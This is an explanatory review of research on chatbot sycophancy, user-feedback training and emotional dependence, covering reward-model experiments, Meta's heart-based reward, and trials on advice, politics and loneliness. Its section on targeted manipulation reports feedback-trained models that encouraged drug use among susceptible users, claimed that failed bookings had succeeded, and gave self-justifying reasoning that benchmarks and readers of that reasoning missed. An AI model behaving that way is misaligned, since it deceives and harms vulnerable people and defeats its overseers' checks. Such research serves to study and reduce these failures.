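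To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As the number of candidates in best-of-N sampling grew, the chosen replies became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Such opposite effects from a single reward model may help explain the mixed results for Claude 2. The proofs assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, which no real system has.

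### Raising the weight on real users' approval

Meta has run an experiment much like the worked example. Users of its chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the reward's weights on helpfulness and safety the same across versions and varying the weight on hearts. They then compared the versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

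| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts also had lower safety scores than the baseline. One reason may be that users rarely put a heart on a refusal, so the predictor gave low scores to some justified refusals. The models' tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and a more cheerful tone does not by itself show that the models became less candid.

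The goodbyes arose because people often put a heart on the last message of a friendly chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight began saying goodbye when users weren't leaving, in one case repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

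A company that wanted longer conversations would not have chosen this result. Approval was correlated with retention across Meta's users, however. People whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, and the figure for thumbs-up was 5%. But people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return, so training a model to collect more hearts would not necessarily make anyone come back. Han and colleagues do not report whether it did.

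### Targeting a susceptible minority

A model can raise its average approval by treating different people very differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user tells a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. In another, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. When bad behaviour could win approval from all the simulated users, the model learned within a few rounds of training to encourage the drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

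Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so the team made only some of the therapy users susceptible. These users' background notes suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged them. The other users seemed independent and gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in that group and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It still did so when the notes did not describe the susceptible users as gullible, so it could distinguish them by other cues.

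The formula for mixing rewards helps explain this. It applies separately to each context, and a message with cues that the user is susceptible is a different context from one without them. In the ideal case, the model's behaviour towards susceptible users depends on what they approve of, not on their share of the population. A real model needs enough examples to learn from, but 2% was enough here.

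Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks didn't detect the change, since the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as it had before training. Reading the model's reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Whether this would happen in a real product depends partly on whether real users give such feedback. Williams and colleagues argue that it is plausible for a small minority, but concede that one of their settings, in which the user takes the chatbot's advice and then rates the conversation, is unrealistic. There is some evidence that the effects of training on simulated people can carry over to real ones. *Moloch's Bargain*, a study of models that compete for audiences, reports that training on simulated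 customers also made a model's product descriptions more persuasive to real people, although selling a product is very different from gaining a vulnerable person's approval.

The objection that the models tested were too small is weaker, because harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Today's leading chatbots are far more capable, which could make them better at picking up cues about a user, but they go through safety training and monitoring that these experiments did not reproduce.

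### How much sycophancy comes from preference training

Experiments on small models with public training records challenge the idea that raters' preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of these models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

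This fits the earlier finding that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. It does not entirely rule out human preferences as a cause, because other chatbots write some of the examples that developers use for fine-tuning. If those chatbots learned to flatter from preference training, a new model can learn flattery from their examples at the start of its fine-tuning. The open models also learned from fixed sets of comparisons, while OpenAI and Meta used reactions from their own users.

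The evidence on models fresh from pre-training is less clear. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that these models rarely abandoned a stated answer when the user objected, whereas every post-trained model they tested did abandon answers. But in the tests by Yang and colleagues, pre-trained models gave up correct answers more often than their fine-tuned successors. Pre-trained models are hard to test in conversation because they have not yet learned to converse, so the results may depend heavily on how each team prompted them and which answers it counted.

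### Remedies and their measured effects

The simplest remedy is to put less weight on approval. At Meta, a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3 avoided the repeated goodbyes and most of the loss in helpfulness, but it also lost most of the gain in hearts. Han and colleagues think some trade-off is unavoidable. The team behind Meta's characters adopted a different limit after one version scored too well on its reward model and lost engagement. They decided that a new version should beat its predecessor on that model less than 65% of the time. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. This rule helps prevent a loss of engagement, but it would not stop flattery that actually raises engagement.

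A developer can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. In the worked example at λ = 1, this penalty is 0.2. It makes the two totals equal and returns the flattering reply to 50%, its share in the starting model. The penalty therefore can't remove sycophancy that was there before reinforcement learning, which is most sycophancy if the results from open models hold more widely. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues don't test the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

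Another approach is to correct the preferences that the reward model has learned. Sharma and colleagues did this simply by adding an opening exchange to each conversation the reward model scored, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Choosing replies with this version consistently produced less sycophancy than choosing them with the original. For each of the hardest misconceptions, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies, and the original reward model chose the best. About 75% of its choices were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth.

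Removing bad examples from the training data had uneven results. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to discard conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, even if the simulated user liked them. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking. Mixing in standard safety data worked less well. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, the therapy chatbot remained harmful, though its benchmark scores improved.

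Rewarding how a model gets its result may work better than rewarding the result alone. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained only to change a listener's beliefs behaved much worse and sometimes made things up. Combining explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that accounted for their methods could make them both better behaved and more persuasive. This is encouraging for chatbots, although the experiment was about persuasion, not flattery.

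OpenAI has promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but none of these experiments trained a model on it. Chai measured retention after thirty days, but its filters predicted only what users would do in the current conversation. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict from a chatbot's replies than hearts are. Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback over up to ten steps of a conversation, but the training was too unstable to produce more harm than training on one or two steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long periods improve.

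## Experiments on what flattering advice does to people

Psychologists, computer scientists and economists have tested whether sycophancy changes what users believe, what they do or how likely they are to come back. They randomly assigned people to chatbots that differ in how readily they take the user's side. Most participants were American adults who take part in online studies for pay.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

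In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with human advisers. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

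Stanford University (2026), where the team works, says that models endorsed users 49% more often than people did across these two sets. The figure seems to be a gap in percentage points. On the advice requests, people endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 points higher. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero because of how the team chose them, and the models averaged 51%.

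The human advisers' answers came from professional columnists and top-voted Reddit replies, according to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Friends might well be kinder, or less honest, than these advisers.

A third set of prompts described harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models also endorsed these acts in 47% of the replies that took an explicit position. The median model took an explicit position on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 prompts, so a typical model explicitly endorsed roughly one harmful act in ten.

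### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

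| Experiment | Participants | Effect of endorsement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma; warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined dilemma; reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| Real conflict; live chat | 800 | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where participants were about 10% less willing to make amends after endorsement. These ratings measure stated intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised. The closest measure of behaviour was a letter to the other person. After candid advice, 75% of letters contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

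Neither a warm tone nor the supposed author of the reply made a significant difference to either judgement, although people trusted the same words more when they thought a human had written them. Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the replies' effect.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because readers tended to take neutrality as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an experiment with 1,099 people that included a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had talked to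 the neutral one. This experiment measured different outcomes, but it gives some reason to think the effect of endorsement alone is smaller than the differences in the table.

There is also no way to know who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants who became more confident that they were right may have been right.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, because the effects held across differences in personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. That conclusion applies only to the kinds of people who took part. The team steered the live chats towards minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, so the results can't show how endorsement affects someone who is manic or suicidal. A single session also can't show how a false belief grows over a long exchange.

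### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people talked with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot told to validate their views, one with a chatbot told to question them, and one with the ordinary chatbot. A control group talked to GPT-4o about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5, and the topics were abortion, immigration and healthcare.

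People who talked to the validating chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their opinions, while those who talked to the disagreeable one became less so. The validating chatbot also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

The third experiment tested two parts of sycophancy separately. Some versions of the chatbot gave facts that supported or opposed the participant's view, while others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts mainly drove the change in opinion, so a chatbot could entrench someone's political views without praising them. Validation mainly drove how much participants enjoyed the chat.

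These results come from chatbots instructed to take a side. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the ordinary chatbots in these experiments had no effect on attitudes. Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in how often people changed their policy opinions after talking to candid, ordinary or sycophantic versions of a chatbot. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the candid version, compared with 3.6% of those with the ordinary one.

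### Sycophantic advice compared with no advice

Conlon and Schwardmann compared deciding alone with deciding after talking to a chatbot, in an experiment with 1,510 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to invest a sum of money. Many of the choices had real payoffs. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, talked for a few minutes to a chatbot that behaved much like ChatGPT, or talked to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

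The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, the gap between people leaning in opposite directions shrank by about a fifth, from 1.03 to 0.81 standard deviations. It should have widened if people took the chatbot's considerations at face value, and 82% of the 249 researchers who gave predictions expected it to. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as without any chatbot.

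Conlon and Schwardmann found, as Cheng and colleagues did, that additional sycophancy moves people towards what they already favoured. The two teams differ on whether people would have been better off not asking. Conlon and Schwardmann think that even slanted advice contains useful information, and that people who are used to a chatbot's flattery allow for it. In support of this, the ordinary chatbot made answers more accurate on questions with a correct answer, and the gap shrank more among people who used AI at least weekly.

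The result may not carry over to personal advice. Few people are deeply attached to their first thought about how to divide $3, and the chatbot received a fair description of each problem. When a user asks about a quarrel, the chatbot gets only that user's side.

Agreement may hinder learning even on an impersonal task. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with feedback from a chatbot. The chatbot either behaved normally or gave examples chosen to confirm or to challenge their guesses. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that using AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

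### Which version people prefer, and what a market rewards

In the experiments on quarrels, people rated sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality than candid ones. After the live chat, they trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and rated their likelihood of returning to it for similar questions 13% higher, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Rathje and colleagues also found that people preferred validating chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose them more often.

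*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports the clearest test of which chatbot people choose. In it, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with each of three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

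With preferences like these, users would favour flattering versions in A/B tests such as the one used to select the GPT-4o update, even if nobody at the company wanted flattery. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will correct this and suggest that regulators should require audits of models' behaviour before release.

Conlon and Schwardmann disagree that the market is pushing towards ever more sycophancy. Their participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to request it for a later task. That last difference could easily be chance. The requests had real consequences, though, because the researchers honoured them for a random 1% of participants. The researchers also tested 102 other models, including several from 2026. All raised more considerations for the user's leaning than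 against it, but none was as sycophantic as the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot, and their average sycophancy had not risen since 2024.

The two sets of findings are compatible. People preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that disapproved, argued or carefully avoided affirming them, but not to an ordinary chatbot, either in this experiment or in Naveed and Fain's studies. Competition could therefore keep sycophancy near its present level without driving it higher.

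It is less certain that people use a chatbot more when they approve of it. Naveed and Fain counted the messages people exchanged with each version and found no significant difference, but the conversations had a set task and paid participants had little reason to keep talking.

### Whether people notice

People can recognise flattery when a questionnaire asks about it. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. Yet Cheng and colleagues' participants often called sycophantic chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who saw an adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its endorsement. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered validating chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Someone who is sure of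 their own view may take a chatbot's agreement as a sign of its good judgement.

Many users notice a chatbot's flattery without being asked about it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had tested ChatGPT by proposing deliberately bad business ideas, which it praised. Others put the same question to a rival chatbot or reworded it to see whether the answer changed. Those who disliked the flattery wrote instructions demanding criticism, learned to skip the compliments, or switched to another product.

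However, Noshin and colleagues estimated that about as much of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour (9.96%) as negative (9.46%). They counted words in posts they had found by searching for terms related to sycophancy, so the figures don't measure how common either view is among ChatGPT's users. But the near tie does show why complaints on a forum might not outweigh approval in a company's data.

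### When support helps

Some of the positive posts came from people dealing with trauma, isolation or mental illness. They said ChatGPT's validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and a few credited it with saving their lives. One compared this validation to unconditional positive regard, Carl Rogers's principle that a therapist should accept a client without judgement.

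These accounts are a serious objection to treating all affirmation as harmful. A woman whose partner abuses her may need to hear that she is not to blame, and telling her so is not sycophantic, because it is true. Accepting a person also differs from endorsing everything they do. Since a warmer tone didn't change people's judgements in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot could in principle be kind to someone while telling them they owe a friend an apology.

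It may be difficult to keep a chatbot comforting while removing its agreement with users. In another experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Both had the same instructions on tone, but people felt that the sycophantic one gave them more emotional support and recognized their strengths more. They saw no significant difference in practical advice. Naveed and Fain had told their candid chatbot to be respectful, but users still found it less respectful than the others.

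The forum posts can't show how often validation helps, because people it harmed may not have recognised the harm or may have died before they could describe it. One user on the forum with health anxiety wrote that ChatGPT gave them illness statistics when asked, which fed the anxiety, and then offered more. Noshin and colleagues suggest that affirming chatbots may have a therapeutic use under professional supervision, which ordinary ChatGPT users don't have.

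## The OpenAI and MIT trial of emotional dependence

Emotional dependence takes weeks or months to develop, so an experiment built around one conversation can't detect it. Interviews with users of the companion app Replika give some idea of how it starts. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), which reviews this research, users came to trust the chatbot more over time and told it more about themselves. People in distress and isolation could become attached to it when it gave them comfort and a sense of security. Emotional use is also common outside companion apps. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults before a trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such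 as ChatGPT, and 4% did so daily.

Researchers measure dependence with questionnaires, many adapted from research on addiction. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) describes the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, on which people report whether they are preoccupied with ChatGPT, struggle to limit their use, lose sleep over it, hide it from others or turn to it to relieve anxiety. A high score means that a person reports several of these problems, but it is not a diagnosis.

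In spring 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of dependence on ChatGPT. One analysed how people were already using the product, and the other was a randomised trial. OpenAI staff worked on both.

### Emotional use among ordinary users

In the first study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million conversations. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They compared "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day, with a random sample of voice mode users. To protect privacy, a language model rather than a person checked the conversations for 25 signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "sweetie".

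Power users showed every sign more often, but a small minority accounted for much of the difference. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most showed a typical sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. It appeared regularly in the top tenth, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. Most people's habits changed little during the study, but a small group showed more emotional signs over time. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives was responsible.

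They also surveyed 4,076 users, of whom 1,743 were power users. Power users and the other users gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. People chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although voice mode had first come out on phones. The answers may therefore not represent voice users in general.

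### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second study, which recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants received a ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with no upper limit. They received $100 for completing the study.

The team randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT: one that used text, one with a distant, professional voice, and one with a more engaging voice than usual. The team also assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation. Some people received a personal topic each day, such as their most treasured memory, some received a practical one, such as how to budget, and the rest talked about whatever they wanted. These combinations made nine groups of about 109 people.

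| Outcome | Scale | What it covers | Range | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8 | Feeling isolated or without company | 1–4 | Start |
| Socialising | LSNS-6 | Contact with relatives and friends, and support from them | 0–5 | Start |
| Emotional dependence | ADS-9 | Needing the chatbot emotionally and feeling distress without it | 1–5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use | PCUS | Preoccupation, loss of control and interference with life | 1–5 | End of week 1 |

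The team first measured dependence after a week, so the trial could not detect any dependence that developed in the first few days and then stayed level.

The first published analysis reported several differences between the groups, including that people with either voice version were less lonely and less dependent than people with text, once the analysis adjusted for how long each person had used ChatGPT. But that adjustment can create a difference where none exists, because the assigned version may affect how long people talk. If speaking makes long conversations easier, someone who talks for twenty minutes a day may be about as lonely as average, while someone who types for twenty minutes may be unusually lonely. Comparing these two people would make voice look beneficial even if it had no effect on loneliness.

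The revised paper, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of either the chatbot version or the kind of conversation on any of the four outcomes. This is the trial's main causal result, and it makes large effects unlikely, but with about 330 people per version, the trial could easily have missed small ones.

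Overall, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised less. The trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because it had no comparison group without a chatbot.

### Why the heaviest users fared worst

Most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required 140 minutes over the month, but a few used it far more. Phang and colleagues report that people who spent more time using it tended to be lonelier at the end. The heaviest users also socialised significantly less than before and scored significantly higher on dependence and problematic use.

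This is the trial's best-known finding, but it is a correlation. The team assigned the version and the topic at random, but participants chose how long to use ChatGPT. Imagine that 100 of 1,000 participants go through a breakup in the second week. They become lonelier, see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT for half an hour a day instead of five minutes. If ChatGPT has no effect on them, the heaviest tenth of users will still end the month lonelier, on average, than everyone else. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not fix this, because the breakups had not happened yet.

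Dependence may cause heavy use as well as result from it, since a person who craves the chatbot will use it more. The scale for problematic use also asks about trouble limiting use, so some correlation with hours of use is almost inevitable.

Heavy use could still be harmful. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people different amounts of use, or change the chatbot feature they suspect of making people dependent.

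### Chatbots that seek a relationship

Kirk and colleagues did the latter. As a language model works, it represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The team found a pattern in these numbers, called a steering vector, that made the model behave as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They then added different amounts of it while the model was writing:

new internal state = old internal state + λ × steering vector

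At λ = 1, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have life experiences and showed an interest in the user as a friend might. At λ = −1, it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0, it behaved normally.

The 2,028 adults from the survey each talked to one of five versions of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomly assigned whether each person discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations. About 89% of participants finished. The table compares the versions designed to build a relationship with those designed to avoid one, and personal topics with political ones.

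| Outcome, on a scale of 0–100 | Effect of seeking a relationship | Effect of personal topics |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | No clear difference |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

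People also felt six points sadder when conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot ended. This sadness grew over the month with every version, but faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

Their enjoyment changed in the opposite direction. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap was four points. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something and wanting it, and Kirk and colleagues argue that the two were diverging. The finding suggests that a company that trains on people's first reactions will overestimate how much they will like a friendly chatbot later. OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in its own use of short-term feedback.

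To look for this pattern in individuals, the team identified people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. About 23% of participants fitted this description, but about a quarter would have done so if both measures had risen or fallen at random, so the figure does not estimate how many became dependent. The difference between the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern. When the comparison combined a relationship-seeking chatbot with personal topics, there was one more for every 11 people.

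Attachment and the desire for future companionship peaked at a warmth of about λ = 0.5. Both were lower at λ = 1, where people seem to have found the chatbot's behaviour excessive. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to λ = 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with 1,506 other people who had only one conversation suggests that political discussion helped a little and personal discussion had no effect, although the team did not assign people to the two studies at random.

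The trial gives good evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment in ordinary adults, but it doesn't show that this attachment harms them. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night might respond differently from a paid participant who talks to one for ten minutes.

### Taking the chatbot away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the team checked whether participants had sent messages from their ChatGPT accounts on any device.

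Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The group also saw people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, but reported no significant improvement in mood or general wellbeing. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

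This is better evidence than the heavy-use finding in the OpenAI and MIT trial, because participants were randomly assigned to give up AI. However, they knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus while the others could earn under $6. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although a reanalysis that accounted for the difference gave similar results. The study also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most dependent on it.

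Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so escaping an emotional attachment does not explain why their loneliness fell. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. The effect was larger for people with older accounts, but it did not depend on how much time they normally spent with AI each day.

### A year of use

Observational studies can follow people for longer than most trials. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), more than 2,000 adults in four countries answered surveys over a year. On a single-question measure, when people used chatbots more for company, they later felt more emotionally isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict how connected people later felt, but people who felt less connected used chatbots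 more later on. Elizabeth Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, that seeking companionship from AI could "potentially exacerbate feelings of loneliness".

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start later tended to use them more for companionship and confide in them more. Those who were still heavily engaged a year later spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing. But the estimated link between companion use and wellbeing through reduced human contact was tiny, about −0.02 standard deviations. The team measured human contact only in the second survey, so the study can't show whether chatbots displaced friends or filled the time of people who had already lost them.

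In a smaller 2024 study, another team asked 89 people to discuss their feelings and struggles with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others carried on as usual. The first group became more attached, but neither group became measurably more dependent. Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 of these people a year later and found that the two groups did not differ significantly in problematic use. Only seven of them scored above the midpoint of the scale.

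Within that sample, problematic use correlated more strongly with using chatbots for emotional purposes (0.69) than with how often people used them (0.44). Suh and colleagues suggest watching for a shift towards emotional use rather than counting hours. But one question on the problematic-use scale is about turning to the chatbot to relieve distress, so emotional use raises a person's score almost by definition.

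### The steps from use to dependence

Researchers have proposed several reasons why using a chatbot might turn into depending on it, including that a chatbot is always available and never tires of a person's problems, as even a close friend might. None of these trials varied when people could reach a chatbot. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment grew even though people had only one short assigned conversation each weekday, so round-the-clock access does not seem necessary for attachment to begin.

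Validation is another proposed cause of emotional dependence. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to a chatbot that took their side, but they were reporting an intention after one conversation. Kirk and colleagues made the chatbot friendlier and more human without separately varying how much it agreed with people, so their results are more direct evidence that warmth causes attachment than that sycophancy does. Some companion apps also try to stop people from leaving, which is a different mechanism from warmth or sycophancy.

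The evidence for self-disclosure is stronger. People who had to discuss personal matters became more comfortable confiding in the chatbot, and the difference in reliance between them and those who discussed policy grew from 7 to 10 points over the month. Part of this gap may come from how reliance was measured, since it included wanting to discuss one's problems with the chatbot, which discussing policy is unlikely to encourage. The Character.AI users who confided more at the start did not go on to use the chatbots more intensively.

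In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving a chatbot access to past conversations made people see it as only slightly more like a friend and had little effect on most other outcomes. People easily noticed when the chatbot remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without that access. Four weeks may be too short for shared history to matter much.

The last step is a loss of human contact, which would leave a person with fewer alternatives to the chatbot. The strongest evidence for this step comes from an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which people who gave up AI saw others more. The experiment shows that AI use can displace human contact, but not that this displacement leads to emotional dependence. No trial described here has followed the same people through all of these steps.

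### Relief from loneliness and reliance without harm

Chatbots can also make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Suh and colleagues note that the relief was greater when people felt heard.

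The benefit is less clear when people use a chatbot every day. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 new university students either texted a randomly chosen student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot worked no better than the journal. But the comparison with texting another student may not be relevant to someone who has nobody to text.

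The same trials provide little evidence that companion chatbots are generally addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming.

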